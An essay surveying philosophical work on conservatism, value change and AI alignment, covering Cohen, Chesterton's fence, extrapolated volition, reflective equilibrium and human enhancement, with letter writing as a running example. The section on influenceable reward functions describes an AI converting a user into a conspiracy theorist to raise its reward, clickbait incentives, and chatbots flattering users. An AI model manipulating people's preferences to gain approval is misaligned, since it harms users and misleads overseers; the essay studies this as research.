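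Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, offers a less demanding basis for keeping a practice. People become attached to things that form part of their lives, even things of fairly neutral value, and breaking the attachment hurts. That is a reason to prefer a thing somebody is attached to over one that nobody is. Quigley's account is the easiest of these to apply, but it may protect a practice only temporarily. If the last people who loved writing letters died and their grandchildren had never started, this reason for keeping the practice would no longer apply.

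### How much better is better enough?

Cohen did not want to keep every valuable thing whatever the sacrifice. He called conservatism "an expensive taste", because conservatives give up some value to avoid destroying things that have it. But he never said how much value they should give up. In a blog post, *The Truth in Conservatism*, Harry (2007) warmly endorsed the main message of Cohen's paper but partly disagreed with his refusal to say how far people should honour the truth in conservatism when it conflicts with other truths.

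In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, Bader (2013) expressed the idea as a formula. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight *x* gets for already existing. People should replace *x* only if *y* − *x* is greater than Δ(*x*). If letter writing is worth 10 and its extra weight is 3, a replacement has to be worth more than 13.

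The formula causes trouble because it can imply that people who rightly opposed a change should be glad of it once it happens. Suppose a replacement for letter writing is worth 12. Letter writing has a total of 13, so people should refuse the replacement. But if they adopt it anyway, it now exists and gets the extra weight too, which raises its total to 15.

The order of the offers matters as well. If people could replace letter writing with something worth 12 or something worth 14, they should choose the 14, because it is 4 better and so exceeds the margin of 3. But if they choose the 12 by mistake, they should keep it, because the 14 is now only 2 better. An AI that followed the formula could therefore approve one drastic change while rejecting two small ones with the same result, which is the opposite of what most conservatives would want.

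Small changes usually avoid this problem because they don't replace the practice. Chess remained chess when its rules changed, and people who take up a better pen or a spelling checker are still writing letters. The margin matters when a change would end the practice. Even then, Bader doubts that extra points capture Cohen's thought, because they still treat a thing as a container of value, with slightly more in it than it seemed to have. He finds it more promising to say that existing things have a status that people should respect. This avoids adding up points, but it gives an AI even less guidance about when something else should override that respect.

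### Practices that do harm

Cohen's principle gives no reason to preserve injustice, because injustice isn't valuable. The hard cases are practices that mix good and bad. Nebel borrows Cohen's example of ancient Egypt, which had both pyramids and slavery. He believes that in most such cases ending the injustice matters more than preserving what is valuable, although people may still have reason to regret what they lose. He also warns that people can use the principle to rationalise a preference they already had.

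Suppose the daughters in a family have always had to write everyone's letters. The letters are warm and hold the family together, but the division of work is unfair, even if the daughters say they like it. Nebel discusses Amartya Sen's point that subjugated people, such as a dominated housewife, may adjust their wishes to what they can expect. Nebel replies that the housewife has good reason not to want domination, whatever she has come to prefer. So an assistant should not treat the daughters' contentment as proof that the arrangement is fair. The family could keep the letters and share the work, which would be one of Scheffler's creative extensions.

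Bader also suggests that if good things get extra weight because they exist, bad things may have to count as extra bad for the same reason. Suppose an existing evil has a value of −10 but counts as −13 because it exists. Replacing it with an evil of −12 would then look like an improvement, although it would make things worse. Once the new evil exists, it counts as −15, so replacing it with an evil of −14 also looks like an improvement. A series of such replacements would end in misery. A conservative can avoid this by giving extra weight only to good things, but Bader thinks Cohen should have explained why good and bad things should be treated differently.

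### Knowledge that nobody can state

The argument from knowledge is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many commentators understand conservatism as scepticism about abstract reasoning in politics, combined with an appeal to living tradition. Edmund Burke gave the classic statement in his 1790 attack on the French Revolution. He thought each person's stock of reason was small, and that people did better to draw on what nations had accumulated over centuries.

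G. K. Chesterton turned this into a rule in 1929. A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton argued that the reformer should first work out what the fence was for, and could then perhaps remove it. People may have built it for a reason the reformer doesn't know.

Practices can work even when nobody knows why. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. They scrape it, grate it, wash it and let parts of it stand for two days before baking. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so the remaining steps look like wasted labour, and a reformer seeking efficiency would have cut them. But a person who skipped them could poison themselves over many years, and would be unlikely to trace the illness to its cause.

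In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen applies similar reasoning to the bias itself. He suggests that the inclination to keep things as they are probably has some lasting adaptive value, even when people can't give reasons for it. This is plausible as a general guess, but it can't show that any particular attachment is wise.

The argument is weakest when someone can explain what a practice does. Chemists can now explain why the cassava needs its two days, and can test whether a quicker method removes the cyanide. An AI might do the same for many other practices, and Chesterton's rule would then permit change. But the explanation has to be complete. A fence that keeps cattle in may also stop snow from drifting across the road, and someone who finds the first use may not look for the second. An AI that has learned mostly from text is particularly weak here, because the argument concerns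 what nobody has written down. A good check is to ask it to predict what will happen if people drop one part of a practice, and then to try dropping that part on a small scale.

Changed conditions also weaken the argument. If the farmer sold the cattle decades ago, the fence may now be useless. People once relied on letters for news they could get no other way, and the telephone ended that need. But people still grieve, quarrel and make up much as they did in Burke's time, so what letter writers learned about condolence may be less outdated than what they learned about the post.

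A practice's survival is not always a sign of hidden benefit. Foot binding lasted for centuries in China, though generations of girls suffered from it. Survival is the strongest evidence of benefit when people were free to give the practice up and could compare the results, and it is weak evidence when the people it harmed had no say.

### A conservative design for AI

David Manheim and a co-author applied such ideas to AI in two 2025 essays. They described themselves as part of a conservative minority among alignment researchers. In their terms, conservatives think a social rule deserves respect until someone shows that it does harm, while liberals distrust it until someone justifies it.

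They compared the pressure on old rules to family life. Children who ask to stay up late can lose the argument a hundred times, but one success sets a precedent. Once most ten-year-olds have smartphones, parents who refuse look strange. A parent who has to defend each rule separately will lose them one at a time. They feared that an AI that removed every source of discomfort would be like a parent who always says yes.

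They argued chiefly that conflict and friction help give life meaning. They drew on agonistic democracy, a school of political thought that holds that institutions should contain conflict rather than try to end it. A perfectly accommodating world, like the one they found in Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, would leave people with nothing to struggle over or compromise about. In the second essay, they compared handing humanity's problems to AI with leaving a chess game early and letting the program Stockfish play on, since the person who leaves is no longer playing even if Stockfish wins.

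The comparison works for chess, since difficulty is part of what a player wants, but it works less well elsewhere. The effort of finding words for a condolence letter may be part of what the letter gives its reader, but the effort of finding a stamp is not. Manheim and his co-author did not defend suffering for its own sake, and they supported fighting disease. But they also wrote that friction is critical almost everywhere, and their examples do not support such a broad claim.

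They proposed giving AI systems responsibilities instead of goals. A goal is an outcome to bring about, whereas a responsibility limits how the AI may act. They illustrated the difference with happiness: a right to be happy would require somebody to change the world until people are happy, while a right to pursue happiness would only require others not to interfere unduly. An AI with the goal of strengthening its user's friendships might send a hundred charming notes a week. One with a responsibility to follow existing norms would have to consider whether the friends would mind.

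One proposal is that each AI system should follow existing norms and ensure that the effects of its actions are broadly acceptable. When norms conflict, it should avoid the extreme cases instead of looking for a rule to settle the conflict. Anyone who wants to change the system should first win broad consensus. This protects valuable customs, but it would also protect an unfair one whose victims are few or unpopular.

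The second essay ends with a list of safeguards, including speed limits, veto points, rules that expire, and ways to recover from mistakes. It sums them up with the slogan "If we can't roll it back, we shouldn't roll it out." This standard easily allows handing over one's letters for a month but rules out a permanent change to someone's mind. A mathematics department could probably reverse a one-year trial, but after twenty years it might have nobody left who could teach students to find proofs.

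The slogan forbids too much as a strict rule, because it would also rule out publishing a discovery, which nobody can take back. Doing nothing can be irreversible too. If a community refuses to let an AI record its language because nobody could undo the effects, the language may die with its last speakers.

### Objections and replies

In the discussion that followed, one critic argued that competition would eliminate the norms regardless of what people wanted, because communities that kept their barriers would lose wealth and power to those that dropped them. Preventing this might require a single authority strong enough to enforce the old norms everywhere, which conservatives do not want. Another critic added that people tolerate one another's differences largely because they need one another, and that advanced AI would remove this need.

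Manheim and his co-author replied that they had not claimed that existing norms would survive. They agreed that the present course of AI development threatens all existing values, denied wanting eternal stasis, and said they were first trying to work out what future to aim for. That answer is partly fair, since a practice can be worth keeping even if it is in danger. But in their first essay they had written that the critical question was which vision is achievable without destroying what humans value. Mathematicians already worry that funding and jobs will go to colleagues who adopt AI, and giving each mathematician a conservative assistant would not change that.

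The critic also suggested that liberal norms will suit people better if AI makes them rich. A group fighting off zombies needs loyalty and fixed duties, and can't let a guard leave his post to explore who he is. When resources are plentiful, experiments are less risky and strict rules are less useful. Manheim and his co-author first questioned whether AI would bring abundance. They then argued that people would go on competing for whatever remained scarce, noting that people now regard internet access and washing machines as necessities. This shows that conflict would probably continue, but not that the old norms would still be the right ones for managing it.

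The authors had also criticised extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should follow people's idealised wishes, for assuming that everyone's values would converge. A critic answered that it is designed to act only where people's considered wishes agree, and that those wishes might be conservative. The authors accepted that the procedure allows for lasting disagreement, but said that its supporters expect most of it to disappear. They also feared that an AI that resolved conflicts efficiently would destroy something people value.

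The critic thought that this argument would also count against democracy, markets and mediation, since they resolve conflicts too, and that nobody should prefer war. Manheim and his co-author then narrowed their claim. They don't think conflict is good in itself, but they object to solutions that bypass the people involved. This version is much easier to accept. Two sisters who settle a quarrel with a mediator's help have still settled it themselves, but they wouldn't have if their AI assistants had exchanged apologies for them.

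### The humans who served the ants

An AI can also fail people by protecting what they already do. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines a world in which humans serve ants. In the first of its invented memoirs, the humans build bridges for the colonies and kill anteaters with spears. Then the ants begin to die in large numbers. The humans have never studied disease, because no ant could have asked them to, so they keep building bridges for the survivors while the colonies collapse. This does not trouble them much, because they are still doing their tasks well.

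Other memoirs loosen the restrictions. In one, the humans may study the world but act only in ways that ants can recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use a fungicide. In another, the Ant Hill is sacred. Humans spread across the galaxy to defend it against every danger, but they may not alter it, so the ants can never live on another planet, even if they would like to.

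In one memoir, humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them in vast farms and release them beside ant colonies. An AI rewarded for keeping challenge in people's lives might likewise create challenges that nobody needs.

In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. Its members disagree about the method, and Conitzer doubts the question has a meaningful answer, because an ant that understood spaceships would no longer be much like an ant.

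Conitzer was writing about AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond ants, not about human practices. Most choices about practices are less extreme, because people can understand the alternatives once someone describes them. Suppose a letter writer's old friend has lost her sight and told only the assistant that reads her post aloud. If the writer's assistant learned of this with the friend's permission and simply kept posting handwritten letters, it would be acting like the humans in the first memoir. Unlike them, it could explain the problem, and the writer could decide to record the next letter instead.

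## Which of a person's wishes should the AI serve?

People who leave a practice often want different things at different times. Suppose that in March, someone with forty unanswered letters asks an assistant to write all their letters from now on. In June an old friend says she misses hearing from them, and they regret the decision. By October, after much thought, they want to write to a few people themselves and leave the rest to the assistant. An AI can't serve all these wishes at once, and in March the person has expressed only the first.

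### What choices reveal

The simplest policy is to infer what people want from what they choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how AI researchers usually do this. They assume that people are more likely to choose an option the better it suits them, and often write the assumption as

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

Here P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, U(c) is how much they expect to gain from it, and β measures how reliably they choose the option they expect to gain the most from. They choose at random if β is zero, and almost always choose that option if β is very large.

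Suppose the letter writer sends the assistant's draft nine times out of ten. Under the formula, β times the draft's advantage is then about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. The advantage could be 2.2 for a careless chooser with a β of 1, or only 0.22 for a careful one with a β of 10. The person might even prefer to write their own letters and keep acting against that preference, with an advantage of −2.2 and a β of −1. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Armstrong and Mindermann, which showed that favouring simpler explanations does not rule out perverse ones like this last one.

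Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that an AI should start from people's preferences. People form their preferences from reasons and values, and may have no common scale for comparing a free evening with a friend's pleasure. Someone who says that a machine-written condolence would be "cold" is giving a reason that wouldn't appear in a record of their clicks.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers usually try to improve on people's first reactions by having them reflect. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman described how this works in logic. People drop a rule of inference if it leads to a conclusion they can't accept, and they reject a conclusion if it breaks a rule they won't give up. John Rawls brought the method into ethics in 1971 and called its end point reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and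 political philosophy. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Collect considered judgements, which are those people make when they are well informed, calm, and have nothing to gain from the answer.
2. Look for a principle that fits these judgements and explains them.
3. Where the principle and a judgement conflict, revise whichever seems less convincing.
4. Continue until they agree. This is a narrow equilibrium.
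5. For a wide equilibrium, also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and any relevant facts and theories, and revise again.

*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the narrow version to writing a grammar, which sets out the rules a speaker already follows. With the wide version, people can be persuaded to speak differently.

The letter writer's request in March is hardly a considered judgement, because they made it in front of a pile of forty letters. Their regret in June may not be one either, if it was mostly guilt. On a calm Sunday they might agree to the following:

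- Nobody minds if birthday notes are all much alike.
- It would be wrong to send a bereaved cousin a letter that a machine wrote.
- It was fine to copy out a poem in the last condolence letter.
- They would feel cheated if their old friend's long letters turned out to be a machine's work.

They first try the principle that they should send only their own words. That explains their judgments about the condolence letter and the friend's letters, but it rules out the poem, and they are more confident that sending the poem is acceptable than that the principle is right. They then try the principle that if a reader will take a letter as a sign that the sender has been thinking about them, the sender should have been. The poem meets this standard because choosing it took thought. They will write the condolences and the long reply themselves and let the assistant write the birthday notes. Their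 principle now fits their judgments about the individual cases, which is a narrow reflective equilibrium, and the result is close to what they wanted in October.

They widen it by considering the rival principle that only the letter's effect on the reader matters. A well-judged draft might comfort the cousin more than a clumsy letter would, though perhaps not if she knew where it came from, and they could ask her. They might also wonder whether their principle only justifies an old habit, or whether they would miss the effort of finding the words. They could keep the principle, or decide to send drafts to everybody and say so.

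Richard Brandt objected that a person's confidence in a judgement is no evidence that it is true, so the method may only make their prejudices consistent. The objection is less serious here than in ethics generally, because much of the question is about what the letter writer wants. It still matters where the cousin is concerned, because the cousin's feelings do not depend on the writer's principles.

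A more serious difficulty is that one person may have several equilibria. The letter writer could have started out convinced that an evening in company is worth more than any letter. They might then have settled on the principle of giving people time instead of paper, handed every letter over to the AI, and used the free hours for visits. These views would be just as coherent. Rawls conceded that the result might depend on the starting judgements and the course of reflection. When two people reach different conclusions, T. M. Scanlon advises finding where their reasoning diverged and checking whether either made a mistake there. If neither did, he thinks both views may be equally justified. Applied to the letter writer, this would leave them free to choose, but an assistant trying to find what they "really" want would have two answers.

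The order of the questions matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of cases swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. An assistant that first asks how many hours the letters take may therefore lead someone to a different equilibrium than one that first asks who would miss them. Defenders reply that people who know about such effects can correct for them. The assistant could help by going through the questions in both orders and telling the person if their answers differ.

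*Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* mentions the complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. The complaint is fair when applied to the narrow version, since a lifelong letter writer's first judgements come largely from writing letters. In the wide version, a person may completely change their views. But the wide version has no end if taken literally, and someone who reflects for only twenty minutes will probably keep views close to those they started with.

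### Extrapolated volition

A capable AI might predict what people would want if they had time to reflect. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed giving this task to a superintelligent AI. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his volition, because he chose the box only to get the diamond.

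Yudkowsky's AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". He added the last condition because people form their views with other people, and he did not want to predict what someone would become alone in a padded cell. For the letter writer, knowing more might mean learning that the old friend rereads every letter, and being more like the person they wish they were might mean being more patient.

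He named three things that make such a prediction less reliable. Spread means the result is unpredictable, for instance if the letter writer is equally likely to keep writing letters or stop. Muddle means the person's wishes contradict each other, so they would complain about the chore if they kept writing and about loneliness if they stopped. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the present person. It is short if they would readily agree and long if they couldn't understand the wish at all.

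In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would act for humanity as a whole, and only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. He thought that a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so the AI would not simply follow the majority. This could save a practice with a few devoted followers. Where humanity's future course is unpredictable, the AI would leave options open and wait. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would stop or call a programmer.

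Parts of Yudkowsky's proposal sound conservative. He wanted the AI to be slow to approve changes and quick to heed objections. If our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, he thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The same reasoning could apply to handwritten letters. But before finishing the essay, he came to worry that such rules would create too much inertia, and he moved them out of the AI's starting design.

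He also expected people to discover that some ordinary customs are crimes, which he thought might include sending children to school. He asked whether people in the past should have a veto over the future, and imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. So the AI would start out neutral about old practices, and would protect or end them according to what people would want.

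In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky described the aim as superposing the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species, so his proposal also has the problem of the starting point. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who is curious about how a mathematical game behaves. If an AI imagines the hunter with a scientist's education, the result may be a new person with new wishes, much as Conitzer's ant would no longer be an ant once it understood spaceships.

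Yudkowsky did not want people to treat their friends this way. He thought a helpful human should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, and should accept Fred's answer if he says, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree." He made an exception for superintelligent AI, because a foolish wish granted with that much power could kill the person who made it. A letter-writing assistant is much more like a human friend than a superintelligence. In March it can warn the person that they may come to regret the decision, but it shouldn't refuse to help because it guesses they will regret it by October.

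### Must reasonable people agree?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, think that the search for idealised wishes rests on a doubtful assumption, the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that rational people would end up agreeing if they had enough time, information and freedom from bias. They say that extrapolated volition and reflective equilibrium both seek a clearer view of some underlying truth about values. They compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They think a theory without convergence suits human societies better, because many disagreements have survived education, information and time to think.

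Leibo and colleagues take their image of a quilt from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who likened moral progress to sewing together many different patches. Traffic laws, courts and parliaments let people live together without sharing values. So instead of asking how to align AI with human values, Leibo and colleagues would ask "How can we live together?" They want AI systems to have more information about their surroundings and to keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. They also think communities should be able to adapt the systems to their own norms, and that many overlapping bodies, from individual users to regulators, should share authority over the systems.

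The criticism is only partly fair, because Yudkowsky planned for wishes that diverge and Scanlon accepted that there could be more than one equilibrium. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that sophisticated versions of extrapolated volition are cautious, but object that they still give idealised wishes authority over the ones people have. This objection applies even if nobody assumes complete agreement.

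This approach works well for condolence letters. Some families would find a machine-written letter insulting and others wouldn't care, so it is more useful for an assistant to know which kind of family it is dealing with than to know what mourners everywhere would want after long reflection. The approach works less well for someone who wants to escape their own family's customs, because an assistant whose norms are set by the family may hold that person to them. Dividing authority between the user and the family leaves open whose wishes the assistant should follow when they disagree.

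*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, rejects both aggregating people's preferences and deferring to communities without limit. It argues that even coherent, locally legitimate preferences can lead societies into dysfunction. It would have AI aim for competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to local values only where they are compatible with those limits. In most decisions about letters, the AI could adapt to local values, but honesty might still matter if it helped someone pretend to an old friend that they had written every word themselves.

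### When the AI changes the wishes

A person's present wishes can conflict with their later ones, and an AI can influence what those later wishes are. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* gives the example of deciding whether to become a parent. Should people go by their present values, or by those they expect to have once the child arrives?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models such cases mathematically. A standard model of an AI's decisions has possible states of the world, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores the results. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function,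 and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. One version of a person may therefore give a high score to something that another version hates. If no policy is best by the standards of every version the person could become, the model alone doesn't determine what the AI should do.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob scores this material at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. Suppose the AI tries to maximize the sum of the scores Bob gives in each round. Showing him the material totals zero after two rounds, the same as leaving him alone, but 100 after three and 800 after ten. An AI that plans at least three rounds ahead will therefore convert him. Similarly, an assistant could accept a few weeks of complaints from a letter writer to gain years of approval once that person no longer cares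 about letters.

Shortening the AI's planning horizon removes some of these incentives but not all. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately and damages a reader's trust only later, so a system that plans less far ahead has more incentive to use it. Carroll and colleagues then compared eight notions of what an aligned AI should maximise.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
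|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The AI can ignore every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Early wishes may become locked in |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help them develop better, and may still influence them badly |
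| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must leave their development unchanged | The AI can often do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person at the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | The AI can often do nothing |

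Initial reward can lead the AI to change people, although the AI seems to gain nothing by doing so. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his wishes, it will convert him again whenever he recovers. The AI may also change people to serve their early wishes. In a story adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it won't make him happy. The AI encourages him, he becomes a poet, and he hates it. If his original ambition is the standard, the AI should keep encouraging him forever.

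Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to optimizing real-time reward. Companies often train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which is more like optimizing final reward and may help explain why chatbots flatter their users. Carroll and colleagues class extrapolated volition as a privileged reward.

ParetoUD is their own proposal. The AI may act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as if it had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, it must choose one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. An assistant could remind the letter writer of birthdays and look up addresses, which the version who loves writing letters and the version who hates it would probably both welcome. It couldn't take over the writing, because the version who loves it would object. Doing nothing usually leaves a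 practice as it is, so the rule tends to preserve practices even when no one has argued that they are valuable. But it may not preserve letter writing if the practice is already dying out, since doing nothing would let the decline continue.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small and invented, and they assume that the AI knows every version of the person. The examples prove that each notion can fail, but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story about the same numbers could make the influence look desirable. Bob's figures would also fit a pupil who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, so the figures alone aren't enough to distinguish education from corruption.

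In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) ask how a person's preferences should develop over time. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The letter writer may want to go to bed, aim to thank an aunt by Friday, think of themselves as someone who keeps in touch, and value kindness. An assistant's draft serves the want and the goal but may gradually undermine the identity.

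Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that after making a choice, people often come to like the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if they had no strong preference before. So if the letter writer is content after six months of drafts, that is weaker evidence that they chose well than it seems, and the same applies to someone who decided to keep writing and is glad of it. Kanwal and Tran want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, free from manipulation and acceptable to them on reflection. These are sensible aims, but pursuing them would give designers a large say in how people's wishes develop, and coherence may conflict with what a person accepts on reflection.

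### Changing one's mind legitimately

The researcher Nora Ammann looks at how a person's values change instead of asking which version of the person is right. Ammann imagines three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love jazz. Finley watches the jazz videos a recommender system keeps offering and becomes obsessed. All three end up with the same taste, but most people would say something went wrong in Elsa's case and not in Daniel's.

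Ammann proposes that a value change is more legitimate the more people direct it themselves and the more easily they can slow, stop or reverse it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time, while Elsa's cult worked to prevent her from choosing freely. Finley falls between them. He could have closed the app, but he hadn't set out to learn about jazz, and the company earned money by keeping him watching.

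*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the abstract of a 2023 workshop paper, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. An assistant that nagged someone into giving up letter writing would cause illegitimate change. One that obstructed every attempt to give it up could prevent legitimate change, even if its designers admired letters.

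The second duty is easy to overlook. Ammann, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, warns that measuring what people value narrows their attention to what is measured. If an assistant reports each week how many hours its drafts have saved, the letter writer may stop noticing what the letters did for their friendships. They would then find it harder to change their mind again, even though nobody had argued with or lied to them.

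One critic compared some good changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous, so a person might sensibly commit to finishing. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later orders some. Ammann grants that a legitimacy rule would sometimes block a good change, but accepts this because abandoning the rule risks something much worse. The problem hardly arises for letters, since the person can usually go back.

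Legitimacy doesn't settle what an assistant should do when someone simply wants help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest judging an assistant by the standards of its role, as people judge a secretary, and having everyone the role affects agree on those standards. A good secretary who received the request in March would probably start on the birthday notes, ask about the condolence letter, and mention in June that the arrangement could change. Role standards give designers less to calculate than Carroll's reward functions do, but people already know a good deal about what such a role requires.

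### Wishes that fit narrow options

Even if nobody has manipulated a person, their wishes may have adapted to what they could get, as when the fox in Aesop's fable decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), gives them as one reason not to align AI with the preferences people reveal by their behaviour, because the AI could end up acting on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

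People's circumstances can make them cling to a practice or want to leave it. A woman whose parents let her write the family's letters but not go to university may love writing letters partly because nobody allowed her to write anything else. A man whose teachers mocked his spelling may be delighted never to write again, and a nurse on double shifts may prefer AI drafts only because she has no free evenings. Mathematicians may say they would rather leave proofs to AI when hiring committees have left them little choice.

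How a person came to have a wish doesn't show that the wish is mistaken. Everybody forms their wishes among limited options, and the woman may love letters more than she would have loved a degree. An AI that dismissed adaptive preferences as unreal would most often overrule the people who have had the least say in their own lives. But if it treated every such wish as final, it would help keep their options narrow.

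The AI can usually do better by offering people more options before it decides which wish to serve. It could offer the man dictation, so that his spelling doesn't matter, or take over the nurse's bills and forms so that she has an hour left for letters. It could tell the woman about evening courses without suggesting that she give anything up. It can't shorten the nurse's shifts or change how universities hire mathematicians, but it should at least avoid describing a choice forced by those conditions as a free one. If the man tries dictation for a month and still wants the assistant to write his letters, what his teachers said is no longer much of a reason to doubt that he wants this.

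## How does radical enhancement differ from handing activities to AI?

Radical enhancement, unlike handing an activity to AI, changes the person who has to judge the result. The letter writer who asked for help in March can change their mind by October and still understand why they asked. Someone who raises their intelligence far beyond the human range may later find their old wishes as hard to take seriously as adults find those of a toddler.

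### The case for enhancement

Nick Bostrom has argued that some of the best ways of living may be beyond people as they are now, much as novels and physics are beyond a chimpanzee. The philosopher Julian Savulescu notes that most people approve when parents give a child good food and schooling because these improve the child's life, and he sees no reason to judge a biological change with the same effect differently. He has also argued that parents who can choose between embryos should pick the child likely to have the best life.

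Allen Buchanan, in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), treats literacy, numeracy and computers as enhancements that people have already absorbed. He adds that the benefits often spread, since reading is worth more when other people can write. This helps to answer the objection that nobody gets ahead if everyone is enhanced. The bioethicist Søren Holm asked what status Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would have if everyone could go there. Bostrom and Ord observe that supporters of enhancement find this attitude puzzling, because almost everybody welcomes education, which also aims to improve thinking. Unlike extra height, which may be useful mainly for being taller than others, a good memory helps someone follow a long argument regardless of how well other people remember.

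Literacy is a weak analogy for radical enhancement, though, because people who learn to read can still talk to relatives who never did and want much the same things.

### Gifts and authorship

In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) welcomes cures for disease but is uneasy about making healthy people "better than well". He worries about how the wish for control affects people's attitudes, even if every enhancement works. Parenthood is his clearest example. People choose friends and spouses partly for their attractive qualities, but they don't choose their children, so parents learn to love someone they did not design. Sandel also thinks that luck supports solidarity. People who know they could easily have been born less talented have a reason to share with those who were, and they may forget that reason once families can buy talent.

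The philosopher Frances Kamm replied that a desire for mastery may be a character flaw without making the act it motivates wrong. A surgeon who operates out of vanity may still be right to operate. Sandel's objection is also weaker when no child is involved, because an adult who wants to understand more mathematics may still be grateful for the mind they already have.

Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature*, objected on the child's behalf that people need to see themselves as shaping their own lives, which is harder for someone whose parents chose their genes to suit a plan. A teenager can't argue with and reject their genes the way they can their upbringing. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, where parents can assume that the child would agree. Critics answer that no child chooses their genes anyway, and that a good memory would help with almost any plan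 the child later makes.

The person in the second case, who wants help planning a large and permanent increase in their own intelligence, is an adult making their own choice. But a version of Habermas's worry still applies, because the enhanced person will have to live with a mind that someone with different values chose, even if they remember being that person.

### Why more might be worse

Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps people within or close to what humans can now do, but rejects radical enhancement. His examples of radical enhancement include running a marathon in fifteen minutes and living for a thousand years.

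Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014) explains the two standards behind Agar's view. On the objective ideal, more of a capacity always makes its owner's life better, even if the later gains are smaller. On the anthropocentric ideal, too much can make life worse, so an extra 100 IQ points might improve someone's life while an extra 500 might harm it. Agar bases this on MacIntyre's distinction between internal and external goods. A cleverer researcher will keep finding more cures, which are external goods. But the internal goods of an activity may depend on having roughly human abilities, so people could lose them through radical enhancement.

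Agar illustrates this with Deep Blue, which stored 700,000 games and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. Someone with that capacity on a chip in their brain could play Deep Blue on equal terms. Agar thinks they would miss out on what Kasparov experienced as he developed his talent over the years, and that the game would lose its point if every player had the chip. A critical review of his book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that the chip would not contain every possible game, so there might still be room for ingenuity. The review adds that if our descendants found today's mathematics boring, they could look for problems hard enough for them.

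That is a good answer to the fear of boredom, but it shows only that enhanced people could have internal goods of their own, not that these would be worth giving up the present ones for. The chip is also an unusual enhancement because a machine still does the calculating, only inside the skull, whereas people who took a drug to learn chess faster would still do the learning themselves.

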